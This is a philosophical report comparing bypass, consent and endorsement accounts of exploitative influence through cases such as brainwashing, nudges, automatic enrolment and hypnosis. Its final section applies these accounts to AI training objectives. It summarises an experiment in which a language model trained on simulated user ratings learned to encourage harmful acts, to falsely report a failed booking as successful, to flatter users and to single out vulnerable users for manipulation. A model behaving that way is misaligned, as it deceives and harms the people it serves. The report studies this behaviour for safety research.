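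We can adapt Christman's test of autonomy by calling an influence exploitative if learning how it worked would alienate the person from the attitude it produced. The bank message is then exploitative, because the recipient's fear would vanish. In the Zurich experiment, a Reddit user who had trusted an invented survivor's story might well drop the opinion it supported. A user who had accepted a sound argument might be furious to learn that a program wrote it but still keep the opinion, so the adapted test would not count that influence as exploitative. Anyone who thinks it was exploitative has to let the judge assess the method separately.

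### The better informed adviser

The best-known idealised judge comes from a theory of what is good for a person. In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Railton argues that present desires are too weak a standard for this, because they often reflect ignorance or confusion. He therefore imagines A+, an idealised version of a person A. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and he makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends.

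In the passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because A+'s situation is too different from A's. A lost hiker needs a map, for example, but wouldn't need one if he knew everything. Ignoring this difference commits the *conditional fallacy*, in which the imagined improvement removes the need we are asking about. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and his better informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

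Such an adviser might approve of a lot of trickery. If a friend falsely told Lonnie that the milk was sour, Lonnie would drink water and feel better. The doctor who frightened Ms Jackson out of her treatment could also claim that her ideal adviser would have wanted her to refuse it. To get an account of exploitation from Railton's theory, we must also ask the adviser how A should be influenced. Lonnie's adviser might answer that someone should tell him he is dehydrated, but full information does not guarantee that answer, because it also depends on whether Lonnie himself cares about being told the truth.

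### Before or after the nudge

Thaler and Sunstein apply a similar idea to public policy when they promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves." *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) divides nudges into three groups. One group helps people do what they already wanted, as when a doctor's text messages remind a patient to take his heart medicine. Another helps with self-control, as when a smoker who wishes he could stop quits because of the grim pictures on cigarette packets.

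The remaining cases are harder because the nudge creates the preference. Mary prefers whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with generous cover. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He will have it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuse it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Both will approve of whichever nudge they get. Sunstein concludes that people's approval can be used to rule out some nudges but not to decide between nudges in cases like these, so the designer has to investigate people's welfare directly.

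The economist Robert Sugden (2016) objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their criterion, a broad one that no longer rules out paternalism and a narrow one that fits few of their cases. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he adds that Thomas's approval may not last. Shortly before surgery, Thomas might look at a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgement varies with the context, we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in. A stable underlying preference would settle the question, but assuming one would bring back the inner rational agent that Sugden and his colleagues reject.

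Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how often people would endorse help with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that the question is very easy to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people use tools that restrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked gamblers out of their accounts, and people used it about 3,000 times a week. That is one lock per 900 users each week, which could add up to nearly 6% of users over a year.

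Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, surveyed people on how acceptable they found interventions to improve their own health, varying who designed the intervention and whether it was transparent. These answers are people's actual judgements, and a defender of the endorsement account needs a reason to replace them with an idealised judge's.

### When hypothetical consent counts

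Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, looks for a reason why hypothetical consent would matter. It seems to matter that an unconscious patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion. But hypothetical consent can also seem worthless, just as water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help someone who is thirsty.

Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion if awake, one because her Christian Science faith, in his example, forbids it, and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks treating the Christian Scientist is more problematic, even if both patients would drop their objections if they were rational and would be happy about the transfusion later. Her objection is deeper, he argues, because she identifies with her faith, so treating her attacks who she is, while the anxious patient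 may regard his fear as something to overcome. Enoch wants the idealised judge to express a person's deep commitments and filter out desires the person is alienated from.

Sometimes even that instruction is unclear. Another of Enoch's patients is just as committed to Christian Science but, if awake, would have given in to the fear of death and asked for the transfusion. Enoch isn't sure whether that request or the patient's deepest beliefs should prevail.

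Enoch also describes a dinner at which his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. His deep commitments aren't at stake, but it is his food, and he should have the last word. He calls this kind of autonomy *sovereignty* and distinguishes it from *non-alienation*, which means living by one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. If Enoch asks for the salt, it is irrelevant that a wiser Enoch wouldn't. The same is true of sex, where the stakes are much higher and no claim about what a person would have agreed to can override a refusal.

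Suppose a father tells his daughter to leave his diet alone, and she secretly trains him to dislike salt. Even if he would be grateful on reflection, she has taken a decision that was his. The approval he would give on reflection can't cancel his actual refusal, so a defender of the endorsement account will need to require actual consent for matters that are a person's own to decide.

### Extrapolating a person's wishes

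The most ambitious version, from AI safety, is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where the results converged and people's wishes cohered.

Yudkowsky starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's volition, even though Fred is determined to commit it.

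Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how far such reasoning has gone. Fred would readily accept a short-distance conclusion once someone explained it. He would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and he would not understand a long-distance one. Two other terms describe reliability. *Spread* is high when the outcome is unpredictable, and *muddle* is high when Fred's wishes contradict one another, as when he would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one.

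Yudkowsky thinks humans should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, "that settles it". This is a sensible precaution for the endorsement account too, since a fraudster or a fanatic could easily claim to know what his victims would want if they were wiser.

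In the first version of the proposal, distance and spread would also weaken the judge's approval much faster than the judge's rejection. If our distant future selves probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, we have a poor reason to fill our lives with it but a good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes. For exploitation, this suggests treating an uncertain rejection as a warning and giving an uncertain approval very little weight.

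### Influence that creates its own approval

Sunstein recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, when Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother. Thinking harder won't help Winston reject his torturers' influence if he thinks with the values they gave him. The problem is worse when an influencer is rewarded for the person's approval.

The influence can be less dramatic, as when a woman sincerely prefers to stay at home because her family would never let her work. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*. Enoch discusses such preferences in terms of sovereignty and non-alienation in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that oppression or manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as the desires those judgements assess. If we add a higher judgement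 to check the first, it needs checking too, and so on without end.

Christman avoids this regress by restricting the conditions of reflection so that nothing guarantees a particular result. He excludes drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops people from considering other ideas, and schooling that leaves little chance to ask questions. These exclusions cover Winston's case, but perhaps not Beth's. She can concentrate, she is free to consider other ways of living, and she may know exactly what the psychologists did and be grateful. We could say that the brainwashing still distorts her reflection because it supplied the values she reflects with, but parents supply such values too.

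A simpler remedy is to ask whether the person would have rejected the influence before it changed them. The earlier Beth would reject the brainwashing, and nothing the psychologists do later can change that. But this test may also rule out good education. A pupil might find poetry ridiculous and not want to become someone who spends weekends reading it. Over two years, a good teacher changes his mind, and he is delighted with the result even though his earlier self would have rejected it.

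The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why better information may not persuade the earlier self. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Before such a change, people can't know what the new life will be like for them, and they would judge it by values they are about to lose. Paul suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

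Her suggestion helps here because it asks the earlier judge about the method of influence rather than the resulting values. The pupil may hate the idea of loving poetry but accept that a teacher should show him poems, tell him honestly what she sees in them, and let him argue back. The table gives plausible verdicts in four cases.

| Influence | Earlier self, judging the result | Earlier self, judging the method | Later self |
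|---|---|---|---|
| The bank message | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, on learning the truth |
| Beth's brainwashing | Rejects | Rejects | Approves |
| Lessons that lead the pupil to love poetry | Rejects | Approves | Approves |
| A doctor who stresses one side of the operation to Thomas | Undecided | Rejects | Approves, unless he comes across the other side |

We get the most believable verdicts in these cases by asking whether the person's earlier self would accept the method of influence. Thomas has no settled view of the operation, but he presumably wants his doctor to describe both sides. That preference would rule out the one-sided advice without anyone having to decide what is best for him.

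The account still has two gaps. A girl born into a cult has no earlier self to consult, because the influence began before she could judge anything. An adult who joined the cult willingly may want protection from every outside argument, so his earlier self would condemn an honest conversation with his sister. A defender could reasonably reply that people may tell each other the truth without needing anyone's approval, but this reply relies on a view about our duties to one another, as the consent account does, rather than on the idealised judge.

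### What full information would do to the judge

Railton's adviser has to know what each possible life would be like for the person. The philosopher David Sobel doubted in 1994 that one mind could hold this knowledge. Some lives can be understood only by living them, and living one affects how the next one feels. Sobel's example is an Amish person who knows nothing of the alternatives in the rest of society. An adviser who had already lived many other lives could not experience that life as the Amish person does. The adviser's memory could be erased before each life and all the memories restored at the end, but it is unclear how the adviser would then compare the lives, or why we should trust the comparison.

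Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. What a person can appreciate depends on their character. A timid person and a reckless one would experience the same mountain expedition very differently, and nobody can be both at once. An adviser who could appreciate every life might have so little in common with the actual person that the person would have no reason to accept the advice.

These are strong objections to defining a person's good by full information, but an account of exploitation needs much less information. The recipient can judge the bank message knowing only that a thief sent it, and Reddit users can judge the comments if they know who wrote them, how and why. Christman similarly asks people to reflect on one attitude at a time, not on their whole selves. In many cases, someone could give the person this limited information about the influence and see what they say.

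Even a little information can distort a judgement, though. Learning about the hunger hormone, for example, can make someone feel like a puppet. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her relationship. Even if the reflection has strengthened her commitment, the announcement may shake her partner, and private doubts can similarly weaken a person's own commitments. He also mentions Thomas Hardy's Jude, who loves his cousin Sue but whose religious upbringing leads him to persuade himself, on reflection, that he feels only friendly concern. A judge modelled on Jude's reflections would reject his love for Sue, even though it is the feeling that is most truly his.

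So we can't assume that the more reflective verdict is the better one. We have to decide whether reflection revealed something about the attitude or merely spoiled it, and more facts about Jude won't always settle that.

### Reflection that ends in different places

The order in which people consider things can also change their conclusions. Take the runner who told her coach to do whatever it takes. He gets her to train by saying that her father would be ashamed of her. Two principles seem right to her when she considers them separately:

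1. A coach may use any method that the runner has authorised.
2. Nobody may use her father's opinion of her to put pressure on her.

Suppose she accepts each principle as it comes up, unless it conflicts with one she has already accepted. If she starts with the first, she will make an exception to the second and approve of what the coach did. If she starts with the second, she will decide that her permission had limits and reject what the coach did. Either way, she will have considered the same facts and principles, her views will be consistent, and her conclusion will look right to her.

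Longer reflection could magnify such differences. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. A long enough education might lead from one set of interests to the other, but a different education would lead elsewhere. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different versions of Fred might write different AI programs after years of study. He also says that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each acceptable by its own standard.

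A defender of the endorsement account can accept that in many cases a person's verdict depends on the order in which she considers the relevant principles. The runner could end up with either view, so perhaps there is no fact about whether the coach exploited her. But if the coach had secretly drugged her, she would reject that whichever principle she considered first. Path dependence makes the account vague in some cases, but it defeats the account only if verdicts on clear cases also change with the order of reflection.

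### Whether a specification has returned

The idealised judge must know the relevant facts, remain free of distorting influences, express deep commitments, and reflect in a way that reveals attitudes without spoiling them. Together, these requirements resemble a description of how a mind should work. Like Dullien's intended machine, the judge exists only in thought, and we are comparing something real with it. A sceptic can fairly ask who wrote the judge's specification.

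A related worry is that the judge is unnecessary. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) adapts an old question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, and asks whether something is in my interests because my idealised self would choose it, or whether he would choose it because it is in my interests. In the second case, we could examine my interests and forget about him. Enoch sets out the worry for hypothetical consent as an argument, which applies to rejection as follows:

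1. The bank message is exploitative in virtue of the fact that an informed recipient would reject it.
2. The recipient would reject it in virtue of certain reasons, such as the lie and the loss of money.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the message is exploitative in virtue of the lie and the loss.
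5. So the recipient's rejection does no work.

Enoch accepts the argument about consent up to the fourth step but denies that the fifth follows. He compares consent with solubility. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and for some biological purposes only the solubility matters. Similarly, a patient might accept a transfusion from fear of death, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the treatment would be permissible whichever of these reasons she had, the best explanation is that she would have consented. One person may reject an influence because it is dishonest and another because it offends her religion. An influencer should take both rejections seriously, even if he shares neither reason.

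The reply works for conditions such as "if she had been awake" or "if she had known about the thief", because we can describe them without deciding what she ought to conclude. It works less well for "if she had been rational", unless that means only choosing suitable means to her own ends. If it means more than that, we may have to decide which reasons are good in order to describe the condition.

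Enoch proposes that idealising is legitimate only if the reason for it is consistent with the reason for consulting the person. We consult people about influence because it is their mind and their life. Correcting a factual mistake respects that reason, but replacing the Christian Scientist with a version of her who has seen through her religion doesn't, even if that version would reason better.

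We could also ask people how they want to reflect. Yudkowsky's proposal includes this, since he wants our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But somebody has to choose the procedure for answering that. Yudkowsky notes that one could call any process an extrapolation of Fred's volition, including one that replaces him with a potted plant and interprets its waving leaves. He thinks Fred would object, and he is surely right, but he is relying on the judgment of Fred as he is before any extrapolation.

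So we are using a specification after all, although a smaller one than the sceptic said was missing. It only has to describe the conditions under which we trust people to decide for themselves such questions as how much fear a bank message should cause or how Beth should divide her time. People who disagree about almost everything else can often agree that torture and false information are bad conditions, though they are less likely to agree on how much philosophy Fred should read.

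### Agreement across ways of reflecting

We may be able to avoid choosing a single best way to reflect. We could list all the ways that seem acceptable, then call an influence exploitative if the judge would reject it under every one, innocent if the judge would accept it under every one, and undecided otherwise. Bernheim and Rangel similarly decline to rank options when choices between them conflict. Yudkowsky's later post *What I Think, If Not Why* contains a similar idea for humanity. It describes an AI that would "superpose the possible reflective equilibria" of the human species (the states in which people's principles and judgements would finally fit together) and do whatever had the most coherent support among them.

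The bank message passes this test easily. The test leaves the runner's case undecided, which seems right. It also leaves Beth's case undecided if her later self is one of the judges, which seems wrong. We could exclude any judge whose approval was produced by the influence. This rule is reasonable, because otherwise more thorough brainwashing would be more likely to count as innocent. It also excludes the pupil who has learned to love poetry, but his earlier self can still approve of the lessons.

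Agreement across several reflections is good evidence only if the reflections differ in ways that could have changed the verdict. If the runner thinks about her coach on ten different nights, alone and exhausted each time, and always rejects his methods, tiredness may explain all ten verdicts. Her agreement with herself would be stronger evidence if she reached the same conclusion after resting, after talking to another runner who likes the coach, and after considering the two principles in the opposite order.

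How much agreement we require also depends on what we want the verdict for. Before publicly accusing the coach of exploiting her, we might want her to condemn him under nearly every way of reflecting. A coach deciding whether to mention her father has other ways to motivate her, so if she would likely reject it under even a few ways of reflecting, that is enough reason not to mention him. Neither standard will help the girl born into the cult, because every judge we could derive from her would start with what the cult taught her.

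## Cases on which the accounts disagree

The bypass, consent and endorsement accounts all condemn the bank message, so it gives us no reason to prefer one of them. These six cases are harder:

- Nadia wants to stop smoking and pays a hypnotist to remove her craving. Assume that the hypnosis works.
- Omar has asked his sister to stop arguing with him about his political party. She gives him one more argument, which is sound, and he leaves the party.
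- An employer puts new staff into a pension plan unless they opt out.
- A waiter tells a regular customer that she looks younger every week. Both of them know that this is flattery, and she leaves a larger tip.
- A receptionist falsely tells a patient that he will lose his appointment for a heart scan unless he confirms it today. He needs the scan and has been putting it off.
- Lena accepts a game's terms of service without reading them. The game gives out rewards at unpredictable moments, and soon she plays for three hours a day.

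The table shows whether each account counts the influence as exploitative.

| Case | Bypass account | Consent account | Endorsement account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested hypnosis | Yes, judging the session alone; no, if Nadia's decision to attend counts | No | No |
| Unwelcome sound argument | No | Yes | Yes, if Omar would reject the method; perhaps no, judging the result |
| Automatic enrolment | Yes, where inertia kept people in; no, where they took the default as advice | No, if staying in counts as agreement; otherwise yes | Depends on the employee |
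| Recognised flattery | No, unless all non-rational influence counts | No | Usually no |
| False deadline | Yes, if acting for a false reason is enough; no, if only the act matters | Yes | No, judging the result; depends on the patient, judging the method |
| Habit-forming app | Yes | No, if accepting the terms is enough; yes, if consent must be informed | Probably yes beforehand; perhaps no afterwards |

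### Requested hypnosis and the unwelcome argument

The hypnotist clearly bypasses Nadia's reasoning, changing what she wants without giving her any reasons. But Nadia went to the session because she had thought about her health, so a defender of the bypass account could say that the hypnosis carried out a decision she had reasoned her way to. On the consent account, the hypnotist doesn't exploit Nadia, because she asked for the treatment. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall distinguishes considerations that remove the disrespect in an influence from those that merely outweigh it. He thinks fully informed, rational consent can remove it, even if the influencer then uses underhanded tricks.

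A harmful upbringing might have led Nadia to make her request, though. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines someone whose family punished them whenever they sought anything for their own enjoyment. This person now sincerely wants other people to have what they want, and approves of this preference on reflection. Pettigrew thinks it is still somewhat wrong for a guest to take an ornament this person offers. If Nadia had asked for hypnosis because of a similar upbringing, the hypnotist might not count as exploiting her under the endorsement account, but on Pettigrew's view her consent would be less than fully effective.

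For Pettigrew, unjust pressure doesn't always spoil consent. One case is Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child gradually changes how Holt sees parenthood, and Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective. Holt had room to form a new view by paying attention to the child, whereas a person who risks punishment for having the wrong preferences has very little room to do so. This distinction is plausible, but it makes the validity of consent depend on how someone's preferences formed, which is the bypass account's subject.

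The verdicts are reversed in Omar's case. His sister did not exploit him under the bypass account, because she appealed only to his reason, but she did under the consent account, because she ignored his request to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome, and judges this excessive but not manipulative. The philosopher George Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be insulting and intrusive, and that it can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to weigh the evidence.

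Marshall argues that people often keep political beliefs for personal reasons, such as staying close to friends and family, and that a persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive. On reflection, a better informed Omar might be glad to know the truth, or he might think it wasn't worth losing his friends over an argument he had asked not to hear. Either way, his sister wronged him by carrying on. But it seems odd to say she exploited his mind when she only gave him a good argument. The consent account is better at identifying intrusions than at distinguishing exploitation from other intrusions.

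### Automatic enrolment

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American company whose employees originally had to sign up for its retirement savings plan. From April 1998, the company enrolled new staff automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a money market fund unless they opted out or chose something else. Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, 86% of those hired under automatic enrolment took part, compared with 37% of those who had to sign up. A year later, participation among those who had to sign up had risen to only about 49%.

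Madrian and Shea think that the default worked partly through inertia and partly because many employees took it as advice from the company. The bypass account treats these differently, because an employee who stayed in without ever thinking about it did not respond to any reason for saving, while one who trusted the company's advice did have a reason, though a poor one if the company had not meant the default as advice. But inertia also kept people out of the plan under the old rules, so if every default that works through inertia is exploitative, the company could have avoided exploiting anyone only by making every employee choose.

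An employer normally needs permission to divert part of someone's pay. If tacit consent is enough, employees gave it by not opting out only if they knew they could leave, and we can't infer from the participation rate how many knew. A defender of the consent account could reasonably ask the company to send everyone a clear notice and a simple form.

The endorsement account gives different answers for different employees. Participation rose most among groups that had seldom joined before, including lower-paid staff. Some of them had probably meant to save, while others may have needed the money for rent. The default also affected people who would have joined anyway. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3%. Only 11% of participants in the earlier group had chosen that rate at the same stage. Madrian and Shea's figures suggest that about 12% of all the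 new employees would have joined without the default, but at a different rate. Many of these people would probably have saved more, so they have the best grounds for complaint.

The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If we count non-participants as contributing nothing, the average across all employees rose from roughly 2.7% (0.37 × 7.4) to 3.8% (0.86 × 4.4). So employees as a whole saved a larger share of their pay, but that doesn't help someone who would have saved 6% and drifted into saving 3%.

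### Flattery, the false deadline and the app

The waiter's compliment gives the customer no reason to leave a larger tip, so it counts as exploitation on any version of the bypass account that forbids all non-rational influence. It doesn't count on Renzo's version, because the compliment doesn't mislead her about anything. A defender of the consent account could say that she tacitly accepts the flattery, but then the waiter would be exploiting a new customer who hadn't yet learned what he was like. A better defence is that he needs no permission, because an ordinary compliment breaches no duty. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, gives the example of complimenting a stranger's outfit, which changes his state of mind without giving him a chance to refuse, yet doesn't wrong him. On the endorsement account, the waiter's compliment usually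 isn't exploitation either, although a customer who added up a year's tips might wish he hadn't flattered her.

The false deadline uses the same technique as the bank message, but for the patient's benefit. It gets him to do something he has good reason to do, but for a false reason, and Renzo counts this as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks that even manipulating someone into achieving their own goal imposes an end on them. The consent account condemns the lie too. On the endorsement account, the patient will presumably be glad he had the scan, but he may dislike how the receptionist got him there. One patient might laugh about it, while another might stop trusting anything the clinic tells him.

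Marshall's distinction also applies here. The benefit to the patient may outweigh the wrong of the lie without removing it. The receptionist would then have been right to lie but would still owe the patient an apology. We can therefore call the deadline exploitative without deciding whether it was justified.

The app works through conditioning, in which repeated rewards build a habit. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that we have a right against some influences that change our mental states through processes insensitive to reasons. One example is the use of loot boxes, packages of random rewards in computer games. Lena may have a reason each time she opens the game, but the rewards would strengthen her habit whether or not she had a good reason to keep playing.

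Lena accepted the terms, which is enough for a version of the consent account that requires only a recorded agreement. If consent must be informed, what she knew also matters. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* contrasts everyday influences such as news and advertising, which people are generally aware of and so can consent to, with those that operate below conscious awareness. Lena knew that she was installing a game, but not that its rewards would make it hard to stop playing. If the company had told her this plainly and she had still agreed, the app would not count as exploitation under the consent account, but it would under the bypass account.

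Before Lena installed the game, she would probably have rejected one designed to take up three hours of her day. Now she may say that she loves it, so applying the endorsement account requires choosing between her earlier and later selves, as it did with Beth after her brainwashing.

### Comparison with computer security

Philosophers developed these accounts to explain manipulation, consent and autonomy. This report adds the following comparison with computer security, which is only an analogy but helps explain why the accounts disagree.

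| Account | Closest security notion | Standard | Who supplies the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Departure from an intended path | Rules for responding well to reasons | Whoever chooses the rules, although they may refer to the person's own values |
| Consent | Unauthorised access | The person's permission, for influences that require it | The person gives or refuses permission; morality, law or custom determines when it is required |
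| Endorsement | A fault that the owner would patch | The person's verdict under better conditions | The person supplies the values; someone else usually chooses the conditions |

Nadia's hypnosis is like a security test in which a system's owner hires someone to break into it. The program departs from its intended path, but the access is authorised. Omar's sister is like a former employee whose password still works. The employee's access is unauthorised, but the program handles the request as its developer intended. Lena's app is like a program with a feature that its owner agreed to install but would remove if they learned what it does.

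In security, one of these notions can apply without the others, and this causes little confusion because an owner can ask separately whether a program worked correctly, whether a user had permission and whether something needs fixing. Arguments about exploiting minds often treat the corresponding questions as one. The analogy is weakest for the endorsement account, because Lena has to judge the app with the mind that the app has been changing, whereas an attacker who changes a server's memory doesn't change what its owner wants.

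### Combining the accounts

Since each account handles some cases badly, we might combine them, as some philosophers have done in defining manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition requires either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Robert Goodin's 1980 test consists of two questions, whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it. The encyclopedia's objection to "either/or" definitions is that they don't explain what the different forms of manipulation have in common.

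If an act had to meet only one account's definition of exploitation, Nadia's hypnotist would be an exploiter under the strictest version of the bypass account, and Omar's sister would be one under the consent account. If it had to meet all three definitions, the receptionist's lie would not count as exploitation if the patient would have forgiven it.

These rules reduce one kind of error by increasing another. Suppose that each of the three accounts misclassifies 10% of innocent influences as exploitative and misses 10% of exploitative ones, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one account misclassifies a given innocent influence is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, while the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

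| Rule for condemning an influence | Innocent influences condemned | Exploitative influences missed |
|---|---|---|
| One account used alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the three is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A majority vote looks best only if we assume that the accounts' errors are independent. The girl born into a cult may sincerely agree to its teaching and approve of it on reflection. The consent and endorsement accounts would then both miss the exploitation because they rely on the judgment of someone the cult has shaped, and they would outvote the bypass account. We also have no agreed list of correct verdicts against which to measure error rates. Someone who thinks that Omar's sister did exploit him will count the bypass account's verdict as the mistake.

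When the accounts disagree, it makes more sense to use them to answer different questions than to go with the majority. Douglas does this with two of them. In one of his examples, your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and has refused to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you pass a small electric current through his brain, which lifts his mood for a week. Douglas argues that changing someone's mental states by purely physical means infringes a right if the change is more than trivial and the person has not waived or forfeited that right. So you needed Lucien's permission because of how the influence works, and you wronged him because you didn't have it. If wronging Lucien also required that he reject the treatment on reflection, his gratitude the next morning could excuse you.

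We could extend this approach to influences that mislead people about their reasons or change their desires through processes that don't respond to reasons. Nadia's hypnotist, the receptionist and the maker of Lena's app would then all need permission, but only the hypnotist has it, at least if consent must be informed. The waiter and Omar's sister would not need permission, although she may have wronged Omar in another way. The endorsement account would apply only when nobody could have asked the person for permission, as with a surprise party.

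This arrangement handles these cases sensibly, but it has some of the same problems as its parts. We would still need to decide which reasons count and how much someone must understand to give permission. Small children can't give permission at all. A sticker chart for brushing teeth works by conditioning, so it would count as exploitation unless parents can give permission on a child's behalf. But if they can, the parents of the girl in the cult could give it too.

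## The accounts as training objectives for AI systems

A philosopher who applies one of these accounts to a case can notice that the verdict looks wrong and revise the account. Training an AI system leaves much less room for such revision. A *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. Developers repeatedly score a large number of the system's outputs and adjust the system to make high-scoring ones more likely. If some outputs score well without having the property the developers wanted, training will reinforce them as much as the rest, and more if they score higher.

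An account can classify nearly every case correctly and still make a bad training objective. Suppose a chatbot could give 10,000 different replies to a hesitant customer, 1,000 of them exploitative, and a test based on one of the accounts catches 999 of those. A chatbot that picked replies at random would give the one the test misses about once in 10,000 tries. But if exploitative replies sell more, that one may score highest of the 9,001 that pass, and a chatbot trained to sell would then learn to give it to every customer. This is why Byrnes wanted a definition that holds up when a powerful system searches it for loopholes.

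### A reply that informs and a reply that pushes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to join a friend's new company. An informing reply sets out what the user would earn and what to ask the friend. A pushing reply says that people with the user's talent don't sit around waiting, and that the chance will be gone by Friday. The table gives invented scores between 0 and 1 from three possible sources.

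| Who scores the reply | Informing | Pushing | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, at once | 0.7 | 0.9 | Pushing |
| An informed judge whom the reply has not influenced | 0.8 | 0.2 | Informing |
| The user, after the reply has influenced them | 0.75 | 0.95 | Pushing |

Waiting for the user's later verdict doesn't help here, although it seems to give them time to reflect. By then the user has resigned and is defending the decision, so the influence has helped produce the user's approval of it. Only the judge's scores favour the informing reply.

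Judges are expensive, so developers might ask them to score a random share q of conversations and let users score the rest immediately. The informing reply then averages 0.8q + 0.7(1 − q) and the pushing reply 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q). The informing reply scores higher when q is above a quarter, which a company might well be able to afford. But this works only if the system can't predict which conversations the judge will see. It also fails if training produces a subtler pushing reply that the user scores at 0.9 and the judge at 0.85, because that reply scores higher than the informing one at every value of q.

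Users also differ. Suppose that 2 in every 100 like being pushed and give the pushing reply 0.9, the other 98 give it 0.3, and everyone gives the informing reply 0.7. Pushing everyone would earn an average of 0.312, and informing everyone would earn 0.7. A system that can tell the users apart would earn 0.704 by pushing the two and informing the rest. Training favours this even though the gain is only 0.004, and anyone who checks the system's behaviour on a few typical users will probably see nothing wrong.

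### Training on users' ratings

A language model learned to do almost exactly this in an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and trained it again. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in 28 settings, which fell into four groups:

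- In conversations resembling therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences.
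- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, all the simulated users rewarded them, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. So the researchers made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings and let only a minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Mixing in ordinary safety data made little difference, even at 75% of the training data.

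The researchers also let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before answering. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. But it poses a problem for Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation, which relies on the influencer's own standards. If we took the reasoning at face value, a model that has learned to describe encouragement to steal as good for the user would not count as manipulative.

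No real person took part in the experiment, and the researchers say that the set-up for the advice conversations was unrealistic. They got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma-2. Their argument requires only that a few real users rate replies the way the simulated users did, which is easy to believe.

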